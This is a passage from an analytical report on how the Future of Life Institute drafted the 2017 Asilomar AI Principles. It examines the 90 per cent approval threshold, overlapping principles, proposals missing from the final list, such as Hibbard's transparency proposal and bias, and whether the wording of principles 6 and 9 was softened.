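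Gizmodo's article may not be independent evidence. It goes from contentious discussions to a "high level of consensus" to a "high bar", and Tegmark uses the same phrases in the same order. Both probably drew on one FLI text, most likely the original version of the post. That version might answer the question, but no complete copy seems to be available. The two paragraphs FLI quoted in its newsletter describe the mood of the conference and hopes for the principles, and do not mention the bar. An email or survey form announcing the rule in advance would show that Tegmark's sentence is misleading.

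The order affects how to read the scores. If attendees knew beforehand that just over a tenth of them could block a principle, some may have voted no in order to block it, and others may have held back mild objections to avoid blocking a principle they found acceptable. If they didn't know, their answers better reflect what they thought, but the organisers could see which principles each possible threshold would remove before they chose one.

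There is no sign that Tegmark used the bar to protect his own preferences. A bar of 85 per cent would have kept "Consciousness caution", one of his favourites. It is impossible to tell without the other scores whether the bar removed a principle he wanted dropped.

### Principles that overlap

Four pairs of principles in the final list largely overlap: 4 and 5, 10 and 11, 14 and 15, and 20 and 21. Each pair may have begun as separate proposals that nobody merged. This is an inference from the texts, as no organiser has explained the overlap.

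The inference is strongest for principles 14 and 15, on sharing the benefits and the wealth from AI. Their wording matches two different documents, the Partnership on AI's tenets and the White House report. Anyone merging them would also have had to choose between two standards, because AI should benefit "as many people as possible" under principle 14, while prosperity should benefit "all of humanity" under principle 15.

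Principles 4 and 5 both ask developers to cooperate, principle 4 as a matter of culture and principle 5 to stop teams from cutting corners on safety. Lin told Conn that he "would lump race avoidance into the research culture". Here too, the two principles likely have different origins, principle 4 in the partnership's tenets and principle 5 in Bostrom's worry about races.

Principles 10 and 11 are both about human values, and Gizmodo confused them. Principle 10 covers "highly autonomous" systems and comes from technical research on alignment. Principle 11 covers all AI systems and follows the IEEE's wording. Rossi, who sat on the scientific committee, wanted principle 10 to also cover systems that work closely with people, and told FLI that she would be "even more general than what you've written". This would have increased its overlap with principle 11.

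The last pair looks different. Principle 20 calls for "commensurate care and resources" in planning for advanced AI, and principle 21 for efforts "commensurate with" the expected impact of its risks. Such an unusual word in two neighbouring principles suggests that one person drafted both, or that somebody split one proposal in two. They could also be competing versions that both passed. A split would have let people who doubted that AI posed an existential risk reject principle 21 without causing principle 20 to fail too.

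FLI may also have kept some of these pairs on purpose. The team had set out to group similar opinions before anyone else saw the list, and it may have considered these principles different enough to keep separate. After both principles in a pair had passed the final survey, FLI could not merge them without publishing a sentence that nobody had voted on.

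## What does a 90 per cent rule do to a list of proposals?

A 90 per cent rule keeps the proposals that few people object to, which are not always the ones people want most. A small group can block a principle, so drafters have a reason to weaken it until that group stops objecting. Even if every principle on the finished list is popular, few people may accept all of them.

The size of these effects depends on details of the final survey that FLI has not published. The numbers in the examples are invented unless a sentence names a source, and most examples use 100 voters.

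### How few people can block a principle

A 90 per cent rule requires at least nine supporters for every objector, so if 100 people vote, 11 objectors can block a principle that the other 89 support. Blocking it would take 26 objectors under a 75 per cent rule and 50 under a simple majority.

The objectors don't have to agree with each other. If six people out of 100 find a principle too strict and five find it too lax, it fails with 89 per cent support. Rewording may not save it, because a change that satisfies one side could lose supporters on the other.

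The rule also gives drafters a reason to split proposals. Suppose a principle makes two demands, and 6 per cent of voters object to the first while another 6 per cent object to the second. The combined principle gets 88 per cent and fails, but if it is split in two, each part gets 94 per cent and passes. Principles 20 and 21 may have come from a split like this.

### Who counts towards the 90 per cent

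Suppose only 70 of 100 attendees answer the survey and 63 of them agree with a principle. Those 63 are 90 per cent of respondents but only 63 per cent of attendees. Eight objectors would be enough to block the principle, compared with 11 if all 100 attendees answered.

FLI writes that each principle had support from "at least 90% of the conference participants". Read literally, this is a percentage of everyone at the conference, including people who did not reply. The scores Tegmark reports make that reading unlikely. If there were 150 participants, a score above 97 per cent would mean that at least 146 replied and agreed during a crowded weekend. That is possible if the organisers held the survey in a full session, but they more likely divided by the number of replies. In that case, a principle could have passed with far fewer than 135 supporters.

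"No opinion" answers raise a similar problem. If 85 people agree, five disagree and ten have no opinion, support is 85 per cent of all answers but 94 per cent of those who took a side. Researchers who measure expert agreement usually state how they handle this. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, counted neutral answers in the total, so each one lowered the score. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* (2025) required more than 80 per cent of participants to agree and fewer than 10 per cent to strongly disagree. It added the second condition so that a large number of neutral answers could not hide opposition.

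If attendees marked a point on a scale, FLI also had to decide which points meant support. Suppose 60 people strongly agree, 32 agree and eight are neutral. The principle has 92 per cent support if "agree" counts and 60 per cent if only "strongly agree" does.

### The pull towards weaker wording

Suppose 80 out of 100 voters support a strong version of a principle. A weaker version keeps all 80 and gains another 12, so it passes with 92 per cent while the strong version fails. All 80 original supporters may prefer the strong version, but that preference doesn't affect the result. With a 75 per cent bar, both versions would have passed and the organisers could have kept the stronger one.

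Weakening a principle can also lose votes. If three of the original 80 supporters decide that the weaker version is pointless and vote against it, support drops to 89 per cent and the principle fails. If the remaining objectors think a principle is too weak, strengthening it could save it. But people who want a strong principle will often accept a weak one as better than nothing, whereas people who oppose a commitment have no such reason to accept a stronger one. Weakening is therefore usually the safer way to gain votes.

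Vague wording can gain votes in the same way. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 50 think fairness means treating everyone by the same rules and 45 think it means giving different groups similar results. A principle that defines fairness either way fails, but one that says only that AI should be fair can get 95 per cent. Aguirre saw some value in this openness. He told Gizmodo, of the phrase "beneficial intelligence", that "we hope people will interpret it in many ways".

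There is some evidence that vagueness can also lower a score. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) cites work by Markmann and colleagues, who found that longer and more abstract statements led experts to more moderate judgments. A moderate judgment on a scale may not count as support, whereas a lukewarm yes counts in full when people can answer only yes or no.

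A high bar may also lead drafters to drop proposals before anyone votes. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg told the student news site CMC Forum that legislation likely to fail under a supermajority rule "never comes to the floor". FLI's organisers could have dropped proposals for this reason. They probably did not have the 90 per cent figure in mind, since FLI seems to have chosen it after the final survey. But they were looking for principles that everyone could accept, and could have guessed which proposals would draw objections.

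### Competing versions on the ballot

FLI put several principles to the vote in competing versions. A ballot can let people support more than one version or make them choose. Suppose 95 of 100 people support an idea but must choose between two versions of it. If 55 choose the first and 40 the second, both fall short of 90 per cent, and the idea drops off the list despite its broad support.

If people can approve or reject each version separately, each can get up to 95 votes and either can pass. FLI's post sounds more like it describes separate approval than a forced choice, but it could describe either.

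Letting people vote on each version separately does not guarantee that either will pass. Suppose 50 of the 95 accept both versions, 25 accept only the first and 20 accept only the second. The first gets 75 per cent, the second gets 70 per cent, and both fail. People may also vote tactically. If they believe that FLI will keep only one version, they may reject one they could live with to help their favourite. If six people do this, a version that all 95 could accept falls to 89 per cent.

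On the other hand, offering several versions of an idea gives it more than one chance to pass. This helps most when each version addresses a different objection, because the organisers can then find out which objection was losing it votes.

### Support for each principle and for the whole list

The 90 per cent rule applies to one principle at a time. If exactly 10 per cent of attendees reject each of the 23 principles, the average attendee rejects 2.3 of them. The number of attendees who accept the whole list depends on whether the same people object each time.

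At one extreme, the same ten people out of 100 reject every principle, and the other 90 accept the whole list. At the other, no two principles share an objector, so ten principles with ten objectors each are enough for all 100 people to reject something. Nobody then accepts the full list, even though each principle has passed.

Between these extremes, suppose that dissent is independent, meaning that rejecting one principle makes a person neither more nor less likely to reject another. The chance that a person accepts all 23 is then 0.9 to the power of 23, or about 9 per cent. The table gives the result for other levels of support, along with the lowest and highest possible shares.

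| Support for each of the 23 principles | Principles the average person rejects | Accept all 23, if dissent is independent | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 per cent | 2.3 | 9 per cent | 0 | 90 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 1.15 | 31 per cent | 0 | 95 per cent |
| 97 per cent | 0.69 | 50 per cent | 31 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.23 | 79 per cent | 77 per cent | 99 per cent |

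People's objections to different principles are unlikely to be independent. Someone who thinks worries about superintelligence are a distraction might reject several of principles 19 to 23 together, and this clustering raises the share of people who accept every principle.

Tegmark said that "most" participants felt comfortable endorsing all the principles. If more than half of them accepted all 23, either support for most principles was well above 90 per cent or many of the objections came from the same people. But the number of endorsements may overstate how many people would have voted for every principle, since Weld signed despite doubts about the wording of many of them.

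The survey also gave people no obvious way to judge the list as a whole. An attendee could support all 23 principles and still think the list was unbalanced or had left out the most important principle. As far as is known, the closest thing to a vote on the complete list was the sign-up sheet on the last day.

### How the rule compares with Delphi studies

FLI's procedure resembles the Delphi method, in which researchers survey experts repeatedly and anonymously to find out where they agree. Schifano and Niederberger list three defining features: participants have specialised knowledge, can answer at least twice, and see interim results they can respond to. FLI surveyed its attendees twice, but it is not known whether the organisers showed them any scores. The organisers also changed the list so much between surveys that attendees had little chance to reconsider their answer to the same sentence.

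FLI's 90 per cent threshold was high compared with those used in Delphi studies. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. The most common definition of consensus was a percentage of agreement, and the median threshold was 75 per cent. Schifano and Niederberger found the same median in 287 health studies from 2018 to 2021, with thresholds that ranged from 40 to 100 per cent and clustered at 70, 75 and 80.

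This does not make 75 per cent the right figure. Some researchers adopt it because others have. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* (2026), for instance, justified its 75 per cent threshold by citing the median from a review of 100 Delphi studies. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues write in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (2024) that there is no gold standard. They suggest a high level of agreement where mistakes could cause severe harm, as in infection control during surgery, and a lower one for choosing research priorities. They also note that five people can reach unanimity much more easily than 95.

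A lower threshold would have been reasonable at Asilomar, because the group was large and a badly chosen principle would have done little immediate harm. But FLI wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision, and it could hardly have called a principle shared if a quarter of the attendees rejected it.

A threshold close to 90 per cent can remove a lot of statements. *Delphi based consensus study into planning for chemical incidents* (Crawford, Mackway-Jones and colleagues, 2004) asked 39 experts about 322 statements. After three rounds, 183 had reached consensus, all with more than 89 per cent agreement. The researchers took the areas without consensus to discussion groups at a conference and identified them as subjects for further work. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (2026) used an 85 per cent threshold and reported the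 items that failed as areas of divergence.

Repeated rounds also show whether an opinion is stable. When Gattrell and colleagues ran their own Delphi survey, with a threshold of 80 per cent, one item on patient and public involvement got 87.5 per cent in the first round, 73.1 per cent in the second and 76 per cent in the third. A survey with only one round could have kept the item. The steering committee later restored it by unanimous decision, which the researchers disclosed and explained.

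FLI's final survey was a single vote, so small differences in score mean little. Suppose each of 100 people has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a principle, depending on their mood or how they read a sentence. The principle would reach 90 votes only about 58 per cent of the time, and totals of 87 or 93 would be unsurprising. In a repeat vote, "Consciousness caution", which failed with 88 per cent, might have passed, and a principle that barely passed might have failed.

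### FLI's account and the ACCORD checklist

ACCORD is a checklist of 35 items that researchers should report when they publish a consensus study. Gattrell and colleagues wrote it for health research and published it seven years after Asilomar, so FLI broke no rule by omitting items from it. The checklist still helps show what readers would need to know to judge the result. The table compares its main items with FLI's published account and with what other sources add.

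| ACCORD item | FLI's account | Other sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the exercise | The organisers, with no description of who did what | Tegmark names four people and some of their tasks |
| How they chose participants | By invitation, with no criteria | No details |
| Research behind the first list | Unnamed reports | Tegmark names five reports |
| Questions and possible answers | No details | No details |
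| Definition of consensus, and the reason for it | At least 90 per cent "support", with no reason | "To set a high bar", in Tegmark and Gizmodo |
| Anonymity | No mention | No details |
| Feedback between steps | A revised list, with no mention of scores | No details |
| Whether the organisers voted or overruled votes | No mention | No details |
| Number of people who replied at each step | No figures | About 150 participants, according to IIIM, but no response rate |
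| Result for each item | At least 90 per cent for all 23 | More than 97 per cent for some, according to Tegmark |
| Items changed or removed, and why | New and competing versions, none of them identified | Tegmark names one failed principle |
| Limitations | None | Criticisms from individual attendees |

The missing ballot form and scores are the most serious gaps, but two smaller ones, about anonymity and the organisers' role, also affect how far the results can be trusted. Logullo and colleagues note that anonymity helps people to speak without pressure to conform, but also means that nobody is accountable for their vote. They want researchers to disclose any role the organisers had in decisions, because organisers can influence a panel directly or indirectly. It is unknown whether the Asilomar organisers voted on the versions they had compiled, and in a group of 150 even five or six organisers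 could have decided the result for a principle near the 90 per cent threshold.

Poor reporting of this kind is common even in research journals. Diamond and colleagues examined 100 studies in which the researchers claimed consensus in 86 but had set a threshold in advance in only 42. Schifano and Niederberger excluded 194 of the 490 papers they considered because it was unclear whether the study met the definition of a Delphi study or how the researchers had defined consensus. Logullo and colleagues found few published examples of researchers listing the items they had removed. FLI wrote its short post for a general audience, and many academic papers of the time would have done badly on the same checklist.

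### The case for a high bar

*Counting the Many* (Schwartzberg, 2014) says supermajority rules are usually defended as providing stability, consensus and protection for minorities. It disputes that such rules are necessary for these goals, but consensus clearly matters for a list that is supposed to express a shared view. If FLI had kept principles with 55 per cent support, it would have published statements in the name of a meeting where 45 per cent of the people disagreed.

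A high bar also spares people the choice between endorsing something they reject and staying off the list of supporters. This matters more when the organisers publish names, because a researcher who disliked two principles might refuse to sign, and critics could then cite the refusal as evidence of a split.

Broad acceptance may be especially useful when nobody can enforce a text. Lin told Gizmodo that norms can shape behaviour without legal penalties. His example was the United States, which had not signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but, he said, followed it anyway. On this view, a principle has more influence if few people in the field would openly reject it. The argument is weaker for a principle so mild that nobody would have to change their behaviour to follow it.

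Another argument, which Schwartzberg traces to Rousseau and Condorcet, is that a supermajority rule can be valuable when one kind of error is much worse than the other. A jury that needs a large majority to convict will free more guilty people but convict fewer innocent ones. For a list of principles, the errors are including a bad principle and leaving out a good one, and a high bar makes sense if the first is worse. There was some reason to think so at Asilomar because, as Gizmodo noted, the list came with no provision for updating it, so a mistake could have stayed there indefinitely. But the principles were voluntary, so people could ignore a bad one, whereas a good principle that failed was lost to readers who might have used it.

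### The case against a high bar

The main objection to the rule is that it gives a small group a veto, whatever its reasons. The 11 people who block a principle may have noticed a serious flaw that everyone else missed, or they may work for companies that the principle would inconvenience.

A 90 per cent rule protects minorities from principles they oppose, but it doesn't help them add principles they want. Suppose 30 of 100 attendees belong to a group that a certain use of AI would harm. They can block any principle they dislike, but they can't add one against that use unless at least 60 of the other 70 attendees agree.

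Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, in a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A 90 per cent rule still treats all voters alike, since any 11 out of 100 can block a principle. But it treats the options differently, because including a principle takes 90 votes and leaving it out takes 11.

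In a legislature, this imbalance favours existing law. The legal scholar Eric Posner notes in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many* that even Schwartzberg accepts some bias of this kind, so that people can plan their lives. That defence applies less well to Asilomar, where the alternative to a principle was no statement, and a new voluntary principle would have upset few people's plans. Developers who had been counting on the absence of a commitment probably had the most to lose, and critics of supermajority rules would see no reason to give them extra protection.

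A 90 per cent rule favours principles that say little. Those that take a side in a live dispute are the most likely to fail, even if a large majority thinks that side is right. An idea with 85 per cent support is left off the list, just like one with 5 per cent.

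## Which subjects and proposals are missing from the final list?

No list of rejected candidates has come to light, so a subject's absence from the 23 principles does not show that attendees rejected it. The only proposal they certainly voted down is "Consciousness caution". The best-documented complaint about a missing principle comes from Bill Hibbard, who wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. But Hibbard was not at Asilomar, and there is no sign that anyone at the conference proposed this.

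### Four explanations for an absence

A subject could be missing for four reasons, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody proposed it | Complete survey replies and breakout-group notes that never mention it |
| FLI dropped it | A report, survey reply or set of group notes that contains it, and a later list of candidates that does not |
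| Attendees voted it down | A final survey form that includes it, with a score below 90 per cent |
| It survived in a softened form | An earlier or competing version that is stronger than the final principle |

Two of these can be true at once, since attendees could have voted down a strong version of a principle and passed a weak one. Of this evidence, only the reports that FLI read are public.

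The conference's confidentiality rules explain only part of the gap. In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that the meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it hard to find out who proposed a principle, but attendees could still have described failed proposals, as Tegmark did.

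A proposal's absence from FLI's interviews is also weak evidence that nobody made it. In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), Schneider, a philosopher, pointed out that the principles did not discuss machine consciousness, and Conn asked what other principles she would like to see. Neither mentioned that a principle on consciousness had come within two percentage points of passing.

The next table rates the evidence that each missing subject was removed during drafting. A removal is documented if a source identifies the proposal and what happened to it. It is plausible if the idea was in a report that FLI probably read, or came up at the conference, so there was something to remove. It is unsupported if the only evidence is that the subject is missing from the final list.

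| Missing subject | Nearest text in the final list | Claim that the drafting removed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public disclosure of the purpose and means of advanced AI | Principles 7 and 8 | Plausible |
| Bias and discrimination | Principles 8 and 11 | Plausible |
| Outside oversight of developers | Principles 8 and 22 | Plausible |
| Penalties | None | Unsupported |
| A procedure for revising the list | None | Unsupported |
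| An answer to whose values count | A question in principle 2 | Unsupported |
| Conditions to meet before deployment | Principles 6 and 22 | Plausible |
| Caution about whether AI is conscious | None | Documented |
| Protection for AI systems that may be conscious | A question in principle 2 | Unsupported |

In all four plausible cases, the evidence fits FLI dropping or condensing an idea at least as well as it fits a failed vote.

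### Hibbard's transparency proposal

Hibbard accepted the view in principles 19 and 20 that AI's potential is enormous. If AI changes life that much, he argued, many of its actions will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. Principle 7 applies only after a system has caused harm, and principle 8 only to judicial decisions, so neither would help someone whom a system was influencing without their knowledge. He concluded that the public could find out how advanced AI was affecting them only if everyone knew what all such systems were for and how they worked.

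Hibbard thought disclosure was also needed because so much of the list is ambiguous. Principles 10 and 11 ask for AI that fits human values, but people's interests conflict. Principle 17 relies on an idea of a healthy society, which people also dispute. Without disclosure, the public must trust "technology elites" to settle these questions reasonably. Principle 12 gives people control over the data they generate but, as he read it, no say in how others use that data. He refused to sign the list because, he wrote, signing would have meant accepting the omission.

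Hibbard also objected that the list warns against an arms race in lethal weapons but ignores economic and political races. A society could satisfy principles 14 and 15, he argued, by paying subsistence benefits to people who lost their jobs while the owners of large AI systems became enormously rich. If technology could later enhance human brains, the gap in wealth would become a gap in intelligence. His political example began with the use of large data sets in the Obama and Trump presidential campaigns. Many internet services are free because advertisers and campaigns pay to persuade the users. If superintelligent companions were funded the same way, and children learned to talk by talking to them, the companions could put extreme pressure on people to conform.

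This objection is only partly fair. Principle 5 covers competition between developers, but only where it threatens safety standards. Under Principle 17, power over highly advanced AI should respect civic processes, which covers some of the political danger. But a company could believe it was following both principles and still conceal how its product persuaded people, which worried Hibbard most.

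The obvious argument against disclosure is that it would help people build dangerous systems. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later attended Asilomar, raised this worry in *Should AI Be Open?* In Hibbard's online thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), a commenter noted that even a researcher at OpenAI, a laboratory founded on openness, had said OpenAI was not obliged to share everything.

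Hibbard had three answers:

- Secrecy also protects misconduct by respectable organisations. Volkswagen could misdescribe what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret.
- Algorithms give bad actors less help than people assume. Hibbard cited Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, who had said that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so and that data was the real barrier.
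- Governments can find secret projects. Advanced systems need a lot of processors, electricity and network capacity, and they have to interact with the world to learn. Governments already search for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could use AI to help look for hidden AI.

The third answer matters most, and it depends on how AI develops. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the first human-level systems would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and would already use them fairly efficiently, making a sudden leap in ability unlikely. If he was wrong, and a small group could run a dangerous system on modest hardware, monitoring electricity use would not detect it. Heavy electricity use also shows only that a large system exists, not what it is for.

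The worry about bad actors applies mainly to disclosing how a system works. A company can say what its system is for without helping anyone copy it. Hibbard wanted both disclosed, and his 2016 essay defended a call for open-source AI. A principle that covered only a system's purpose would probably have met less resistance, but there is no sign that anyone at Asilomar proposed one.

FLI's organisers could have known about the proposal. Hibbard's later essay *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* dates his campaign for transparency to 2008. In 2016 he published an article on it with several co-authors, including the roboticist David Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The organisers are more likely to have come across the idea in the IEEE document, which FLI probably drew on. It proposed a register of AI systems that would have covered much of what Hibbard meant by purpose and means,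 although a register need not be open to everyone. The organisers may therefore have read the idea and left it out.

A broad disclosure principle might have struggled in a vote, because attendees disagreed even about explanations of individual decisions. In Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), the machine-learning researcher warned that a strict demand for explanations could bar machine learning from public systems. Weld told FLI that he thought systems could explain themselves, though how far was still an open question. Their views may help explain why principles 7 and 8 are narrow, but are not evidence that attendees voted on anything broader.

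### Bias and discrimination

The FLI text never uses the words "bias" or "discrimination", and it uses "fair" only once, in a question in principle 2 about updating legal systems. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab nevertheless credits the principles with promoting fairness, so summaries don't reliably show what the list contains.

The drafters had material on bias. The White House report discussed racially biased risk scores, and the Stanford panel wanted to remove legal obstacles to research on fairness. Bias probably came up at Asilomar too, since Selman told Conn about talks there on automated parole and mortgage decisions. Bengio said after the conference that the complexity of AI must not become a tool for abusing minorities. In Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who also attended, criticised a sentencing program used in American courts that he said discriminated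 against black people. There is no record of Selman, Bengio or Walsh proposing a principle against bias.

Walsh's reasoning suggests how bias could have dropped off the list without anyone opposing its inclusion. He regarded the sentencing program as a present-day failure of value alignment, and he wanted to delete "highly" from principle 10 so that it would also cover simple systems. An attendee who agreed could have felt that principle 10 already dealt with bias, even though its final wording applies only to highly autonomous systems. Walsh also found the list too long, and anyone who shared that view had a reason to oppose adding a principle on any subject.

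In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that neither the conference nor the principles reflected the perspective of groups that AI already harms. The text of the principles supports them on bias. Their claim about the conference is harder to accept as it stands, because Selman remembered talks on two kinds of decisions where such harm occurs, and because Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000 when it was about 150. They do not claim that attendees rejected a principle on discrimination.

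### Oversight, penalties and revision

Gizmodo noted that the list had no provision for enforcement and did not call for institutional or government oversight. The firmest language is in Principles 21 and 22, under which risks and self-improving systems "must be subject to" planning or controls, but neither principle specifies who would check. The reports that FLI's organisers condensed had assigned many such jobs to particular bodies. The organisers cut what Tegmark called bureaucratic verbiage, and may have cut proposals for oversight along with it.

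The case for counting penalties as a missing proposal is weaker. Lin mentioned fines for developers who hide security faults when he spoke to Gizmodo, but only as an example of what people want when they ask for the "fangs of law", and he argued that norms also work. He was gloomier in his interview with Conn, where he said that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if norms were the main defence. In a separate interview, Schneider wanted regulators to check AI products before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. FLI published both interviews in April, long after the list was finished, and it had not named Schneider among those present. Penalties would also have been out of place in a voluntary text whose drafters had no power to fine anyone.

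There is equally little evidence that anyone proposed a procedure for revising the list. On its page for discussing the principles, FLI invites the public to comment and sets rules for polite debate, but does not explain how a comment could change the text. The resolution on LegiScan repeated the same 23 principles in 2023, six years after the conference. Walsh called the list a work in progress and compared it to the US Constitution, with its many amendments, but he was mainly arguing for fewer and more general principles, which would last longer.

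FLI could have announced a revision procedure without asking attendees to vote on it, just as the IEEE had decided to publish its document as a draft for comment. The lack of a procedure is therefore not evidence of what effect the 90 per cent rule had.

### Whose values count

Principle 2 presents the choice of values for AI as a research question. Principles 10, 11 and 23 refer to human values and shared ideals without explaining who decides when people disagree. Among the attendees, Lin asked whose ethics developers should follow, and Yampolskiy said that humanity does not agree on common values and that even the shared ones change. In their 2018 *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues asked who determines what is "good" when a technology affects even people who don't use it.

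In Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), John Havens, who ran the IEEE's ethics initiative, recommended established international human rights criteria because people can point to actual UN rules, whether or not they agree with them. Principle 11 mentions rights but cites no UN document. FLI did not name Havens as an attendee, and no attendee is on record as proposing the UN rules.

Havens also saw why drafters might avoid a precise answer. In his experience at the IEEE, making principles universal risked making them vaguer and weaker. Schneider thought adding too much content would make agreement impossible, because values differ between cultures and religions. A principle that named one set of values could easily have fallen short of the required 90 per cent support. But perhaps nobody drafted one. Lin remembered little discussion at Asilomar of what human values are, and thought technologists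 were uncomfortable with the question.

### Limits on deployment

The list has no general test that a system must pass before people use it. Principle 6 calls for safe systems and principle 22 for strict controls on those that could rapidly improve or copy themselves, but neither specifies how much evidence of safety is enough. The list also doesn't ban any existing use of AI, even autonomous weapons. The White House report set a more definite condition, that deployment should wait until there was justified confidence in a system's safety. FLI may have left this condition out, or considered principle 6 an adequate substitute.

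Among the attendees, Weld came closest to asking for limits. He told FLI that an autonomous system with powerful ways to act needs constraints on its behaviour, however intelligent it is. His example was the finance firm Knight Capital, whose trading system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was far more intelligent but could not hurt anyone. Weld thought such constraints were extremely hard to specify, and he did not claim to have proposed a principle about them.

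Bartosch and colleagues wanted a much stricter rule for strong AI, by which they meant systems that can learn in general and develop on their own. They argued that all the necessary safeguards must be in place before such a system exists, because at some point it would improve faster than people could follow, and nobody could correct it after that. In their view, the public might not see that point coming, since developers may keep their progress secret for commercial or political reasons. They compared this approach with nuclear strategy and climate policy, where governments accept the need to prevent a disaster that they could not reverse.

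Asilomar Principle 21 instead requires effort "commensurate with" a risk's expected impact, so a developer who thinks disaster extremely unlikely can justify doing little. Lin saw the opposite problem, that a large enough disaster can dominate the calculation even when its probability is tiny. The German scientists' rule would apply regardless of anyone's estimates. Their paper, published in June 2018, discusses the finished principles, so it isn't evidence that anyone proposed this rule at Asilomar and had it rejected.

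### The moral status of AI systems

Most voters supported "Consciousness caution", but it is missing from the final list because it fell short of FLI's approval threshold. The objectors' reasons are unknown. Some may have found the subject too speculative, while others may have been confident enough about machine consciousness, one way or the other, to see no need for caution.

The failed principle would also have covered only part of the subject of moral status, leaving out how people should treat a system that did have feelings. In the final list, that issue falls under principle 2, which includes the question of what "legal and ethical status" AI should have.

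Schneider wanted more than caution and proposed making it a goal to understand machine consciousness, for two reasons. Selling a conscious product could amount to slavery. Consciousness could also affect safety, by making a powerful system more compassionate towards other conscious beings or less predictable. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) goes further and argues that AI developers need policies on the subject even if they do not study it, because they might create conscious systems by accident.

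There is no evidence that anyone at Asilomar proposed a principle protecting AI systems. Such a principle would probably have been harder to pass than one that only advised caution, because developers would have had to give something up to follow it.

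## Was the wording of the surviving principles softened?

At least two of the 23 principles are weaker than an earlier text on the same subject. Principle 6 makes verified safety conditional, while the matching phrase in the IEEE's report has no such condition. Principle 18 warns against an arms race in autonomous weapons, whereas FLI's 2015 open letter had called for a ban on some of them. It is much harder to show that the 90 per cent rule caused either difference, because FLI has not published the competing versions and short lists of principles tend to be vague whatever the drafting process.

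### "Should", "must" and the limiting words

In FLI's official text, 19 of the 23 principles use "should" and three use "must": principles 13 (liberty), 21 (risks) and 22 (self-improving systems). Principle 9 uses neither word and describes the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems.

The choice of verb matters less than it would in a law, because nobody can enforce the list. It is a bigger weakness that most principles don't say who should act. Only four give anyone a task: development teams in principle 5, designers and builders in principle 9, humans in general in principle 16 and "we" in principle 19. Most of the others describe a good outcome, such as safe systems or widely shared prosperity. No principle contains a deadline, a measurable target or the name of an institution.

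Many principles also contain words that limit them. The table lists the main examples and shows whether the same words appear in an earlier document.

| Principle | Limiting words | What they leave open | In an earlier text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | "where applicable and feasible" | Who decides that verification is not feasible | Not in the matching IEEE phrase |
| 8 | "satisfactory explanation" | Whom the explanation must satisfy | None known |
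| 9 | "advanced AI systems" | Whether builders of simpler systems share the responsibility | None known |
| 10 | "Highly autonomous" | How autonomous a system must be | None known |
| 13 | "unreasonably curtail" | Which losses of liberty are reasonable | None known |
| 14 | "as many people as possible" | How many people that is | Yes, in the Partnership on AI's tenets |
| 20 | "commensurate care and resources" | How much care is enough | None known |
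| 21 | "commensurate with their expected impact" | Whose estimate of the impact counts | None known |
| 23 | "widely shared ethical ideals" | Which ideals, and how widely shared | Yes, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |

The limiting words in principles 14 and 23 were already in the borrowed sentences, so nobody at Asilomar added them to win votes. Some wording also makes a principle broader, such as "real or perceived liberty" in principle 13, which covers people who merely feel that AI is restricting them.

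### Verification in principle 6

Havens, of the IEEE, told Conn that "and verifiably so" was his favourite part of principle 6, because two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still go through a certification checklist together and see what a developer has left out. He thought the words "applicable and feasible" were modifiers that "kind of destroy the sentence", because a developer could always find a reason why they did not apply. The maker of an underwater system, for example, could claim it was too hard to reach.

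Havens overstated the problem slightly. He paraphrased the principle as though safety were optional, but in the published sentence the condition applies only to verification. Under the principle, a system should be safe even if nobody can verify that it is, though outsiders would then have to take the developer's word for it.

There is also a technical case for the condition. Schneider told Conn that she was not sure how anyone could verify a superintelligent program that constantly rewrote its own code. Bartosch and colleagues noted in their German policy paper that complete monitoring is extremely difficult when a system is spread across several countries. An unconditional demand for verification would amount to a ban on such systems. An attendee could therefore have wanted the condition for accuracy rather than as a way out of the commitment.

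### A possible trace of an earlier principle 9

The final text of principle 9 gives designers and builders "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape the moral implications of AI. The version in Conn's interview with Schneider gives them "the obligation and responsibility" to do so, which is stronger because people can decline an opportunity. If Conn copied the sentence from a draft, it would be the only direct evidence so far that a surviving principle became weaker during drafting.

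The variant may only be a mistake. FLI published the interview in April 2017, about three months after finishing the list. Conn's interview with Havens, published the same day, has a third version of principle 9 and prints "delegate positions" instead of "delegate decisions" in principle 16, which looks like a transcription error. But both interviews add the word "for" to principle 23 ("rather than for one state or organization"), so Conn may have used one unofficial copy for both, though whether that copy was an old draft is not known.

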